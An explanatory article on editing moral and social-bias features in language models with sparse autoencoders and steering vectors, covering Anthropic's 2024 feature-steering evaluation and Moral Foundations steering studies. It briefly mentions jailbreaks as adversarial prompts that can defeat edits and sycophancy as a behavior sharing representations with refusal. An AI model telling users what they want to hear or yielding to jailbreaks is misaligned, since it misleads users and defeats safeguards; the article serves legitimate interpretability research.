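# Editing Moral Features in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders, and Whether the Effects Generalize

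## How a moral feature is found and edited in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Any information the model extracts from a story, such as that it involves cruelty, must be encoded in these activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Some features are active mostly on text about suffering, prejudice or the duties of officials. Since 2024, researchers have strengthened and weakened these kinds of features while a model runs to see whether its answers to moral questions change.

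Editing a moral feature often changes a language model's behavior. It is much harder to tell whether the change lasts when a question is rephrased or a user is hostile, and what else in the model changes with it.

### The residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and process them in a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?* that the residual stream forms a direct path from the input layer to the output layer. Later layers can therefore read anything an earlier layer adds, which makes the residual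 stream a good place to look for a concept or interfere with it.

The standard reason for not analyzing a network neuron by neuron is that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs (Anthropic, 2023). For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so stores them in overlapping directions. SAEs are an attempt to separate these concepts.

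It has two halves. The encoder takes the residual vector h and computes a list of feature activations f, and the decoder rebuilds h from that list:

f = σ(W h + c)

h ≈ ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

W, c and b are learned numbers, and σ sets negative or small values to zero. Each dᵢ is a feature's direction in the residual stream, and fᵢ is how active that feature is on the current token. The dictionary has many more features than the vector it describes has entries. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs with about 131,000 features for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 features active per token.

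Training pushes the SAE towards a low squared reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², and a small number of active features. To limit the latter, some designs penalise the sum of the activations, some keep only the K largest, and others learn a threshold for each feature. Training doesn't specify which concepts to find, so the SAE may not learn a separate feature for "fairness". The reconstruction is never exact, and the error e = h − ĥ will matter below.

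### From activating texts to a label

A newly learned feature has a number but no description. To find out what it tracks, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and look for what those passages have in common.

For each of five moral concerns, Yu and colleagues computed a direction from example scenarios and kept, at each layer they examined, the ten features whose directions dᵢ were closest to it in angle. They then ran 50,000 web documents through the models, took the 40 texts that activated each feature most, and extracted the 64 tokens on either side of the peak. GPT-5.1 wrote a short label for each feature from these snippets, with instructions to describe it neutrally first and to assign a moral category only where the snippets strongly supported one. Human reviewers checked the results. The features close to "care"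 were narrower than the word, with one tracking descriptions of physical suffering and another tracking descriptions of emotional distress. The procedure produced no confident label for "loyalty", which Yu and colleagues attributed to the small text sample.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labelling model with human tags. They took posts from the question site Stack Exchange, where users tag their own questions, and matched each tag to the feature that fired on most posts with that tag and few without it.

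A feature's activity on the relevant texts does not establish that it is specific to them. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked for features specific to one human language and found that almost every feature consistently active on a language such as Polish was also consistently active on random strings of tokens. After they filtered those out, fewer than five features per language typically remained. Researchers looking for moral features need a similar control, and Yu and colleagues provided one by contrasting moral violations with breaches of convention.

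What activates a feature can also differ from what the feature does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separates "input features", which detect something in the text, from "output features", which promote particular words in the reply. One input feature in Google's open model Gemma 2 activates on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no recognisable effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". An output feature for "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair at the right strength, but an endless string of "hair" when turned up too far. Few features scored high on both counts. Input features dominated the early layers and output features the late ones. Keeping only features that passed a quick test of their effect on output raised the average number of on-topic tokens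 in a short generated text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

A feature labeled "physical suffering" may detect suffering in a prompt without making the model weigh suffering more heavily in its answer. Researchers can only determine whether it has that effect by intervening on the feature.

### Three ways to edit

The simplest edit adds a direction:

h′ = h + αd

Here d has length 1, and α sets the strength. A negative α reverses the direction. A vector used this way is called a steering vector, and the procedure is called feature steering when the vector's direction comes from an SAE.

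Clamping fixes a feature's activation at a chosen value k, whatever the text. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, introduced it on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAE encodes h, the experimenter overwrites fᵢ with k, the decoder rebuilds the vector, and the leftover e goes back in. Everything except the one feature cancels, which leaves

h′ = h + (k − fᵢ)dᵢ

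Clamping is therefore also an addition, but its size varies from token to token and is almost zero where the feature is already near k. Some researchers don't restore e. Arad and colleagues, for example, pass the decoder's output straight on, so their edit also discards whatever the SAE failed to capture.

The last of the three removes a direction, by subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

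h′ = h − (d·h)d

Wong and colleagues removed features to test their causal role. Removing the features they had found for one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language and hardly worse at any other. But removing the English features changed almost nothing.

Experimenters also choose where to apply an edit. Yu and colleagues changed only the last token of the prompt, because they read the answer off a single prediction. Jørgensen and Hansen edited every token. Results from two such set-ups are hard to compare even at the same α, and α itself means little across models, since residual streams differ greatly in length. Yu and colleagues therefore report the ratio

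ρ = α / r̄

where r̄ is the average length of the residual vector at that layer, measured on 10,000 web documents. They kept ρ between −0.20 and 0.20 in their main experiments. Some features need a harder push than others, and Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the crowding of a feature's direction by its neighbours in the dictionary partly predicts how hard.

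### A worked example

Take a residual vector with three numbers instead of 4,096:

h = (8, 4, 1), with length √(64 + 16 + 1) = 9

Suppose the SAE has two features, and the constants b and c are zero. Feature 1, "physical suffering", has direction d₁ = (1, 0, 0). Feature 2, "medical advice", has direction d₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which overlaps with d₁, as the directions for two related topics plausibly would. If the encoder's row for feature 1 is (1, −0.75, 0), the activation is f₁ = 8 − 3 = 5. If the row for feature 2 is (0, 1.25, 0), then f₂ is also 5. The decoder gives 5d₁ + 5d₂ = (8, 4, 0), and the leftover is e = (0, 0, 1).

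Now edit feature 1:

| Edit | Resulting vector | Length of edit | Fraction of h's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1.8 along d₁ | (9.8, 4, 1) | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| Clamp feature 1 to 8 | (11, 4, 1) | 3 | 0.33 |
| Clamp feature 1 to 0 | (3, 4, 1) | 5 | 0.56 |
| Remove the direction d₁ | (0, 4, 1) | 8 | 0.89 |

Clamping the feature to zero leaves 3 units along d₁ that removing the direction would also take out. Those units come from "medical advice", which points partly along d₁. Removing them is one simple way an edit can cause an off-target effect, a change in behaviour that it was not meant to produce. Only the fraction in the first row falls within the range that Yu and colleagues allowed.

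### A feature compared with a difference of averages

It is possible to steer without an SAE. Collect prompts that show a concept and prompts that lack it, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

v = (average of h over group A) − (average of h over group B)

Yu and colleagues built their dense vectors from a little over 200 one-sentence scenarios per category. The method takes little compute and works on any model whose activations one can read, so they could test dense vectors on 14 models. They could test SAE features only on the four with suitable published SAEs.

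A dense vector has the drawback of containing everything that differs between the two groups. In the toy model, if the suffering texts average (8, 4, 1) and the control texts average (5, 2, 1), the difference is (3, 2, 0), which equals 1.5d₁ + 2.5d₂. The larger term, d₂, is the direction for medical advice, so anyone who labels this vector "suffering" and steers with it is mostly steering towards medical advice. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) describes a real case. Unlike a neutral instruction, an instruction to reason like a Kantian asks for an ethical theory and specifies Kant's, and a vector built from the contrast contains both differences.

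An SAE can in principle split such a mixture into named parts, so that an experimenter can leave out the unwanted ones. In practice, steering with an SAE can depend on the same contrast as steering with a dense vector. Yu and colleagues chose features by their closeness to a dense vector and then added ten of them together, so a badly chosen contrast would distort the results of both methods. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes another common way to choose features, by how differently they fire on two contrasting sets of texts, which also depends on a well-chosen contrast. Researchers disagree about whether SAEs or dense vectors steer better, and much of the dispute is over a benchmark called AxBench.

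### Neurons again

In 2026 several groups questioned whether SAEs are needed. The alternative is to use the model's own neurons, the hidden units of a layer's MLP block, which processes each token separately. When a neuron fires, it adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. This product has the same form as the fᵢdᵢ of an SAE. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treated a neuron as a steering vector that the context activates. They found that neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do.

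*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. A wider debate began in October, when Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding examples. Cammarata estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function and about another 7% have two related ones. On this account, many apparent mixtures of functions grew out of a single one. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

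Cammarata presents the essay's claim as a working hypothesis, and the 90% comes from preliminary audits with a threshold he admits is debatable. Two later papers support the hypothesis with more measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a larger Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also concede that some neurons do mix unrelated jobs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them, and found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron activates for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which are unrelated as inputs, but it adds "John" in both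 cases.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that we understand less than 0.01% of how top models work internally. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number of them. The biggest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if each neuron is readable, a full account of one moral judgement could involve a very large number of them.

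For moral editing, the dispute is mainly about which unit to edit and how much compute that takes. An experimenter can replace dᵢ with a neuron's output vector in every formula above, which avoids training an SAE, but must still show that the edit changes the intended behaviour and little else.

### What researchers count as moral

Studies use "moral" for several quite different targets. Yu and colleagues use questionnaire scores based on Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They measure the model's expected rating on a five-point scale, which is the sum of each rating times its probability. This measure is sensitive, perhaps too sensitive for some purposes. If a model answers only 4 or 5, and the probability of 5 rises from 10% to 40%, the score moves from 4.1 to 4.4 while the most likely answer stays at 4.

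Xu and Sun target ethical theories, and grade free-text answers on how far they apply Kantian or utilitarian reasons. Anthropic's study of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet concerned social bias. Other groups work on refusal of harmful requests, or on broad character, such as a general malice that can appear after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Success on one of these targets is poor evidence of success on another, since a model can give "care" a higher rating and still answer a harmful request.

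### What it would mean for an edit to generalize

All three edits act only while the model runs. Software attaches a small function to a layer, and the function changes h as it passes through. The model's weights, the stored numbers that training produced, stay the same, so removing the function restores the original computation on the same input. Yu and colleagues rely on this for their baseline, bypassing the function at strength zero to recover the unedited scores exactly. After the function is removed, only text the model wrote during the edit can carry over its effects, because that text remains in the conversation and may influence later output.

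Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, so its effect is present in every later run and every copy of the updated weights. LoRA, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. Its effect lasts as long as the add-on is loaded or merged into the weights. A run-time edit, however effective, stops affecting the model when it is turned off.

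Saying that an edit generalizes while it is on can mean four different things, each of which needs its own test. The weakest claim is that the effect holds under new wording, such as a paraphrased dilemma. Xu and Sun test a small version of this by varying whether the instruction comes before or after the situation.

A stronger claim is that the effect carries over to new situations and answer formats. Xu and Sun froze their vectors before scoring them on situations not used to build them. Yu and colleagues moved from one-sentence scenarios to a questionnaire, then to a second questionnaire about personal values and a question on political views. All of these tests have fixed answer options, so they don't show what the model would write in free text.

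Adversarial tests differ from ordinary ones because someone is deliberately searching for prompts that make the edit fail. One example is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. An edit that holds on a thousand ordinary prompts can still fail on a jailbreak that an attacker finds.

The last claim is that the effect survives further training. The test is whether later training removes a change made by fine-tuning or, for a run-time edit, whether a direction computed on the old weights still represents the same feature in the new ones.

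## Social bias and political features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Before asking whether an edit lasts, researchers need to know whether it changes a model's answers on the intended subject and leaves its other answers alone. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was the first broad attempt to measure this for value-laden SAE features. Earlier that year, Anthropic had made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the Golden Gate Bridge by amplifying a single feature, but a few striking examples can't show whether a method is reliable. Claude 3 Sonnet is several generations out of date, so the results don't describe current Claude models, but they remain relevant because Anthropic ran into a problem that researchers were still working on two years later.

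### Twenty-nine features and five tests

Anthropic picked 29 features from a dictionary of millions. Most concerned discrimination, gender, age, political ideology or neutrality, but the full list in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) also includes refusal, empathy and Asian food. The researchers multiplied one feature's direction by a "steering factor" between −20 and 20 and added the result at every token, including those in the user's question.

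Anthropic then gave the steered models five multiple-choice tests. Two measured capability, MMLU in general knowledge and PubMedQA in biomedical research. BBQ covers nine kinds of social bias. Many of its questions describe two people and ask which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. A model that regularly picks the stereotyped person gets a high bias score. The last two tests covered views on abortion and immigration. Anthropic estimated the answer probabilities from ten samples per question, so small differences are unreliable.

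MMLU accuracy changed little for steering factors between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. The experimenters were surprised that the range was the same for all 29 features. Results on PubMedQA were similar.

The appendix shows how the model's text changed as the "gender bias awareness" feature was increased. Asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", the unedited model gave several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With the feature at a factor of 5, the model wrote "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, it wrote about men in elementary teaching and never mentioned the nurse.

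### Effects on and off the target

Many features had large effects at factors between −5 and 5. The table gives the change in each score as the factor rose from −5 to 5, with the political figures in percentage points.

| Feature | What was measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | Anti-abortion answers | +50 |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47 |
| Political neutrality | Anti-abortion answers | +18 (from 32% to 50%) |
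| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9 (direction not stated) |
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6 |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | about −25 |
| Discrimination awareness | Anti-immigration answers | −25 |
| Political neutrality | Anti-immigration answers | +24 |
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias on BBQ | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias on BBQ | +13% |

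The abortion results mostly match the features' labels, but the immigration results don't. The feature for immigrants taking jobs barely changed the immigration answers, while the pro-life feature, which doesn't appear to activate on text about immigration, changed them more than five times as much. In one caption, Anthropic describes the pro-life feature's effect as the largest on the immigration questions, but three other features had larger effects.

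The political neutrality feature is harder to judge. Anthropic treats a 50% rate of anti-abortion answers as neutral, and by that standard the edit worked. But despite the feature's name, turning it up also made the model choose anti-immigration answers much more often.

Turning up the "gender bias awareness" feature made the model more biased on BBQ. Anthropic suggests that the edit made the model overemphasize gender. The nurse example fits this explanation, since the model used the stereotyped pronoun and then discussed the stereotype.

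The most encouraging result came from two features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives", which tended to lower bias on all nine BBQ dimensions. Raising the multiple perspectives feature from 0 to 5 cut age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, although overall bias fell by only about 3%. A model can lower its bias score by answering "can't tell" too often, which would lower its accuracy on questions that do have an answer. The multiple perspectives feature is more convincing because it didn't reduce BBQ accuracy, whereas the neutrality feature did slightly. However, Anthropic measured bias only with multiple-choice questions, so the lower scores don't establish that the model would write less biased text.

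### Prompts had side effects too

Anthropic found similar side effects when it told the model what to believe instead of using the SAE, so the SAE may not be their cause. The experimenters wrote five prompts on abortion and five on immigration, ranging from strong support to strong opposition, and tested each prompt on both topics.

| Stance in the prompt | Abortion prompt: anti-abortion answers | Abortion prompt: anti-immigration answers | Immigration prompt: anti-immigration answers | Immigration prompt: anti-abortion answers |
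|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 13.1% | 40.9% | 6.4% | 38.7% |
| General support | 12.8% | 16.3% | 4.3% | 29.6% |
| Mixed | 46.5% | 34.2% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| General opposition or caution | 83.0% | 51.5% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| Strong opposition | 68.1% | 48.5% | 55.2% | 51.0% |

Switching from a prompt that generally supports abortion rights to one that generally opposes them moved the immigration answers by 35 points, more than any feature edit Anthropic describes did. Stronger wording didn't reliably have a stronger effect. The model chose anti-abortion answers less often when told to oppose abortion in all circumstances than when told to oppose it in general.

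These results suggest that some of the spillover comes from associations the model learned between political views. People who oppose abortion are more likely to oppose immigration, and a model trained on their writing could reproduce that link whether an experimenter prompts it or steers a feature. If so, steering even a perfectly isolated "pro-life" feature might shift the model's answers about immigration. Anthropic called the prompting experiments preliminary, and they covered only abortion and immigration.

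### Labels and effects

Anthropic's diagnosis was that its labels described what activates a feature, which may differ from what the feature does. A label also doesn't specify the direction of a feature's effect. A feature that activates on discussions of discrimination could make a model more discriminatory, less discriminatory, or just more likely to bring up the subject.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, measured how often features' labels and effects differ. They had an AI agent study 250 features of the small open model Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, the agent described what activates it and which words it promotes when turned up, then tested both descriptions. Both held up for 215 features. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29.3% of these. For another 63.7%, the concepts were different but related, such as a feature that fires on "tourism"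 and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". The remaining 7% had no clear connection, such as a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst".

The mismatch is sometimes harmless. Liu and colleagues also count a feature that fires on legal citations and promotes "statutes" as a shift in meaning, though its effect would surprise nobody who steered with it. Other cases would mislead a researcher interested in ethics. The public feature catalog Neuronpedia lists a feature that fires on the word "alone" under "isolation and individualism", but turning it up promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". An experimenter using it to study individualism could easily mistake a general increase in negative language for a moral judgment.

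Even a label checked by steering may hold only at the strength tested. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it fires on phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts". Turning the feature up reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 87.5% to 34.4% at a moderate positive strength and to zero at twice that strength, although the share should not have fallen if the label described the feature's effect. The model instead began describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection".

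Most of the Qwen answers at the moderate strength were repetitive, so the change might be a symptom of breakdown. A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gives clearer evidence. Turning it down reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share that spoke as a collective "we" from 5.6% to 100%, while the text stayed as varied as normal. The edit's length was about a quarter of the residual stream's average, a little above the range that Yu and colleagues allowed in their main experiments. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent switch of this kind, so such switches may be rare.

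The Qwen experiments also showed that testing features one at a time can miss what several do together. Suppressing any one of three features left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but suppressing all three sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe and filled with meaningless codes. Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the experimenters shifted the activations by the same amount in random directions and none of 360 when they suppressed other sets of three features. Anthropic edited its 29 features one at a time and reported no comparison with random directions, so its results can't rule out that some of those features share a function in this way.

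### Choosing features by their effects

If labels are unreliable, one solution is to choose features by what they do to the output. The quick test used by Arad and colleagues starts with the 20 vocabulary words that a feature's direction most favors. It then turns the feature up strongly on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and computes

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked of those 20 words, r is its rank among all possible next tokens, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the edit minus P without it. The "hair" feature described earlier scores 0.81, while the "primary" feature scores 0.000005. Requiring a score of at least 0.01 eliminates about 60% of features.

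The test takes little compute and needs no examples of the concept, but it works better for concepts with their own vocabulary, such as hair. A feature that made a model give fairness more weight in its decisions without mentioning fairness would probably fail. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a selector that ranks features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. Features chosen this way steered better than those chosen by output score on all three models tested.

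Liu and colleagues had a language model choose features from their paired descriptions. On 500 pairs of concepts and features in Gemma 2 2B, this did 30.5% better than filtering by output score and 23.2% better than no filter, which implies that the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter. Arad and colleagues had found large gains from the same filter on Gemma 2 models, so how much it helps seems to depend on the test and the layer.

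*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) documents that many researchers still select features by their activity on contrasting texts. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, experimenters checked this approach by combining the 50 highest-scoring features with 50 drawn at random from those ranked 50 to 150. Some of these combined sets steered better than the top 100. Adding features whose directions were similar to those of the best ones also helped, but usually by only a point or two.

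Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, show that a method can score well while producing poor text. They chose features that fire more on medical, financial or legal text than on general text, and scaled the steering strength to each model's typical feature activations. When they turned up financial features in the small model GPT-2, a classifier labeled 100% of the outputs as finance, including one that began "EUR 1 $10 USD $15 USD investment capital". They also note that topic steering hasn't reliably pushed text away from a topic, and reducing bias often requires doing so.

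Work on dense vectors for social bias has developed separately. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) describes vectors for eight kinds of bias, each built from 300 examples. The experimenters chose each vector's strength by measuring its effect on separate validation data, so they did not need to rely on a feature label.

### Predicting side effects

Testing every feature on every unrelated subject would take too long, so Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict side effects without steering. Duan took 300 features from each of four models and steered with each one to obtain two measurements. The first was stability, meaning how consistently the edit changed the output in the same direction:

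stability = average over texts of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

Here Δᵢ is the change in the model's next-token scores on text i, and Δ̄ is the average change. A value of 1 means the change always lies along the same line. The second measure was collateral spread, the number of features in a later layer that shifted noticeably, divided by the size of the edit's effect on the output.

Duan then tried to predict these measurements from properties known beforehand, such as how crowded a feature's direction is and how strongly it points towards particular output words. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured raw number of later features disturbed was 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama, features predicted to be "clean" had about a quarter less collateral spread on new texts than those predicted to be "messy" (0.209 against 0.281). The clean features were no more stable, though,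 with a stability score of only 0.22.

No single property worked for every model and SAE. Crowding best predicted side effects in GPT-2, but the link to output words best predicted collateral spread in Llama. When Duan switched to a Llama dictionary four times as large, screening helped with stability instead of collateral spread. A researcher would therefore have to refit the predictor for each model and SAE. Duan's measure also counts disturbed features rather than changed opinions, so it could flag the pro-life feature as risky without showing that editing it would change answers about immigration.

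Some side effects may be unavoidable for any method that edits activations. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* finds that refusal, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) share internal representations in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and that changing one of these behaviors alters others asymmetrically. Anthropic's prompts had similarly asymmetric effects. Abortion prompts moved immigration answers by up to 35 points, while immigration prompts moved abortion answers by up to 22.

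### Steering against stereotypes after fine-tuning

Side effects can also depend on a model's training. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared steering against stereotypes in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, and in fine-tuned ones. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

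An overall bias score can hide this difference. Suppose a model gives 50 stereotyped answers, 30 that go against the stereotype and 20 irrelevant ones, so 62.5% of its relevant answers are stereotyped. If an edit turns all 20 irrelevant answers into ones that go against the stereotype, that share falls to 50% and the model looks unbiased, but it still gives 50 stereotyped answers.

Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning confines activations to fewer directions, which makes unrelated behaviors overlap more and edits less precise. If they are right, this matters for most practical uses of steering, because chat models are fine-tuned. Many public SAEs, including two of the three that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used, are trained on pretrained models and then applied to chat versions. A feature that reduces stereotypes cleanly in a pretrained model therefore needs testing again in the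 chat version, with separate counts of stereotyped, counter-stereotyped and irrelevant answers.

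## Moral foundations and human values in open models

Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test of SAE features for moral concepts. They started from a psychological theory of morality, found directions for its categories in 14 open models, and then looked for SAE features that pointed in the same directions. Anthropic instead started with features whose labels looked relevant and then measured their effects.

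Moral Foundations Theory grew out of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that people reach moral judgments mainly by intuition. It sorts these intuitions into several foundations. Care concerns suffering, fairness concerns cheating, loyalty concerns betrayal of one's group, authority concerns defiance of legitimate leaders, and sanctity (or purity) concerns degradation and disgust. Psychologists call the first two "individualizing" and the other three "binding". As *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, liberals put more weight on the individualizing foundations, while conservatives value all five more equally. Rival theories include one that reduces all moral judgment to perceived harm.

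### From vignettes to a steering direction

Yu and colleagues began with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence scenes in which someone does something wrong. GPT-5-mini wrote more scenes in the same style, and experts reviewed them. One new scene for the care foundation describes a girl smirking when a stranger drops a phone on a train. In a survey of 39 people, the new scenes averaged 3.31 out of 5 for wrongness and the originals 3.45, a negligible difference.

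The dense vector for care, v, is the average activation over the care scenes minus the average over a control set of social-norm scenes, in which people break conventions without doing anything immoral. Both sets describe odd behavior in the same format, so the subtraction should cancel what they share and leave what is specific to care. Yu and colleagues also compared the emotional tone of the moral and control scenes. The moral scenes weren't uniformly more negative, but on a scale from −1 to 1 the authority scenes scored 0.20 lower than the controls and the loyalty scenes 0.20 higher, so individual vectors may still encode some emotional tone.

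The next test applied the vectors to Reddit posts that human readers had labeled by foundation. In every base model, posts about a foundation tended to lie further along its vector than non-moral posts, at least at the best layer. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, which had the clearest separation, a post about a foundation lay further along the vector than a non-moral post only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

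For the SAE edit, Yu and colleagues added up the ten features with the highest cosine similarity to v, giving each equal weight. They rescaled the sum to length 1 to compare it with v.

### How far the ratings moved

The main outcome was the model's rating on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2, a recent revision of the standard survey. Yu and colleagues steered at seven strengths, with ρ from −0.20 to 0.20, and fitted a straight line to the change in rating at each layer. A layer qualified if the line sloped upwards and explained at least 90% of the variation. With dense vectors, 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation had a qualifying layer, and they used the one with the steepest line.

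That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because many random directions would probably pass too. A small push in any direction usually changes a smooth function roughly in proportion to the size of the push. There are also dozens of layers to search, and a random direction should raise the rating at about half of them. Yu and colleagues do not report steering with random directions, so the size of the effects matters more than the number that passed.

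The effects were real but mostly small. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was 1.42 per unit of ρ, so the strongest edit in the main range raised a rating by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The effects also differed by foundation. In that model, care responded almost six times as strongly as authority to an edit of the same magnitude.

Post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into a chat model, had opposite effects in different model families. It raised the slope from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B, but cut it by a factor of about two to four in all four Qwen models.

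One might conclude that Qwen's training fixed its moral views more firmly. But the slope also depends on how confident a model is in its ratings. Suppose an edit changes the model's raw score for rating t at rate gₜ. The expected rating S then changes at the rate

dS/dα = Σ pₜ (t − S) gₜ

where pₜ is the probability of rating t. If the model only ever chooses 4 or 5, and p is the probability of 5, this becomes p(1 − p)(g₅ − g₄). At p = 0.5 the first factor is 0.25, and at p = 0.98 it is about 0.02. The same internal effect would move an undecided model's rating about thirteen times as far as a confident model's.

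Some evidence supports each explanation. On a separate question about political views, steering left the answers of all three Qwen2.5 chat models unchanged to three decimal places, as one would expect from very confident models. However, post-training also made the five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B's activations on the Reddit posts, a measure that doesn't depend on ratings.

### SAE features against dense vectors

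Yu and colleagues compared SAE directions with dense vectors on four models and five moral foundations. The SAE direction had a steeper slope in 17 of the 20 cases. It helped with loyalty and authority in Llama's chat version, where the dense vectors had done little. They argue that post-training partly merged these two concerns with ordinary social norms, so subtracting the social-norm average removed some of the signal, which the SAE features could still capture.

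The result shows less about individual features than it seems to, because the selection rule made the combined direction resemble the dense vector v. Suppose each of the ten features has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with v, and their remaining parts are at right angles to one another. The parts along v add up to 2, while the other parts combine to a length of about 3.1, so the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.54 with v, much higher than that of any single feature. Yu and colleagues did not steer with features one at a time, or with ten features chosen by another rule, so a feature labeled "physical suffering" may contribute nothing by itself.

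Some of the labels also fit the theory only loosely. The features that GPT-5.1 assigned to care, and that human reviewers accepted, include one for descriptions of low-calorie food. Those assigned to authority include one for polite, expert-style answers and one for mentions of assistants and their job titles. A direction built from features like these could change a rating for reasons that have little to do with morality.

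The dense and SAE edits are also hard to compare because each method used its own best layer. In the capability tests on Qwen2.5-7B's chat version, the dense edit was at layer 3 and the SAE edit at layer 16. The residual stream tends to grow with depth, so the same ρ produces a larger absolute change at a later layer. Yu and colleagues point out this bias and avoid it when choosing layers within a model, but it may still affect their comparison of slopes from different layers.

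SAE steering could also reduce accuracy more than dense steering. The capability test was 2,000 questions from MMLU, the general knowledge benchmark that Anthropic also used. With dense steering in the main range, none of the 11 models tested lost more than 2.25 percentage points, and nine lost less than one. Doubling the strength lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's base version by up to 5.2 points. With SAE steering, three of the four models lost at most 1.3 points, but Llama-3.1-8B's chat version lost about 3.4 in either direction, compared with 0.6 or less under dense steering. A fairer comparison would measure how far each method moves the ratings for the same loss of accuracy.

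These figures should be read with some caution. The unedited accuracy of Llama's chat version is 62.9% in the dense test and 65.2% in the SAE test, although both should use the same questions. That gap is nearly as large as the losses being measured. The chat version of Qwen3-30B scored only 26.5% before any edit, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so edits had little room to lower its score. Its base version scored 76%. The scoring method is the likely cause, because it reads the answer from the probabilities of the letters A to D, which may not suit how the chat version begins its replies. Both failures among the 70 dense-steering tests also came from this chat model.

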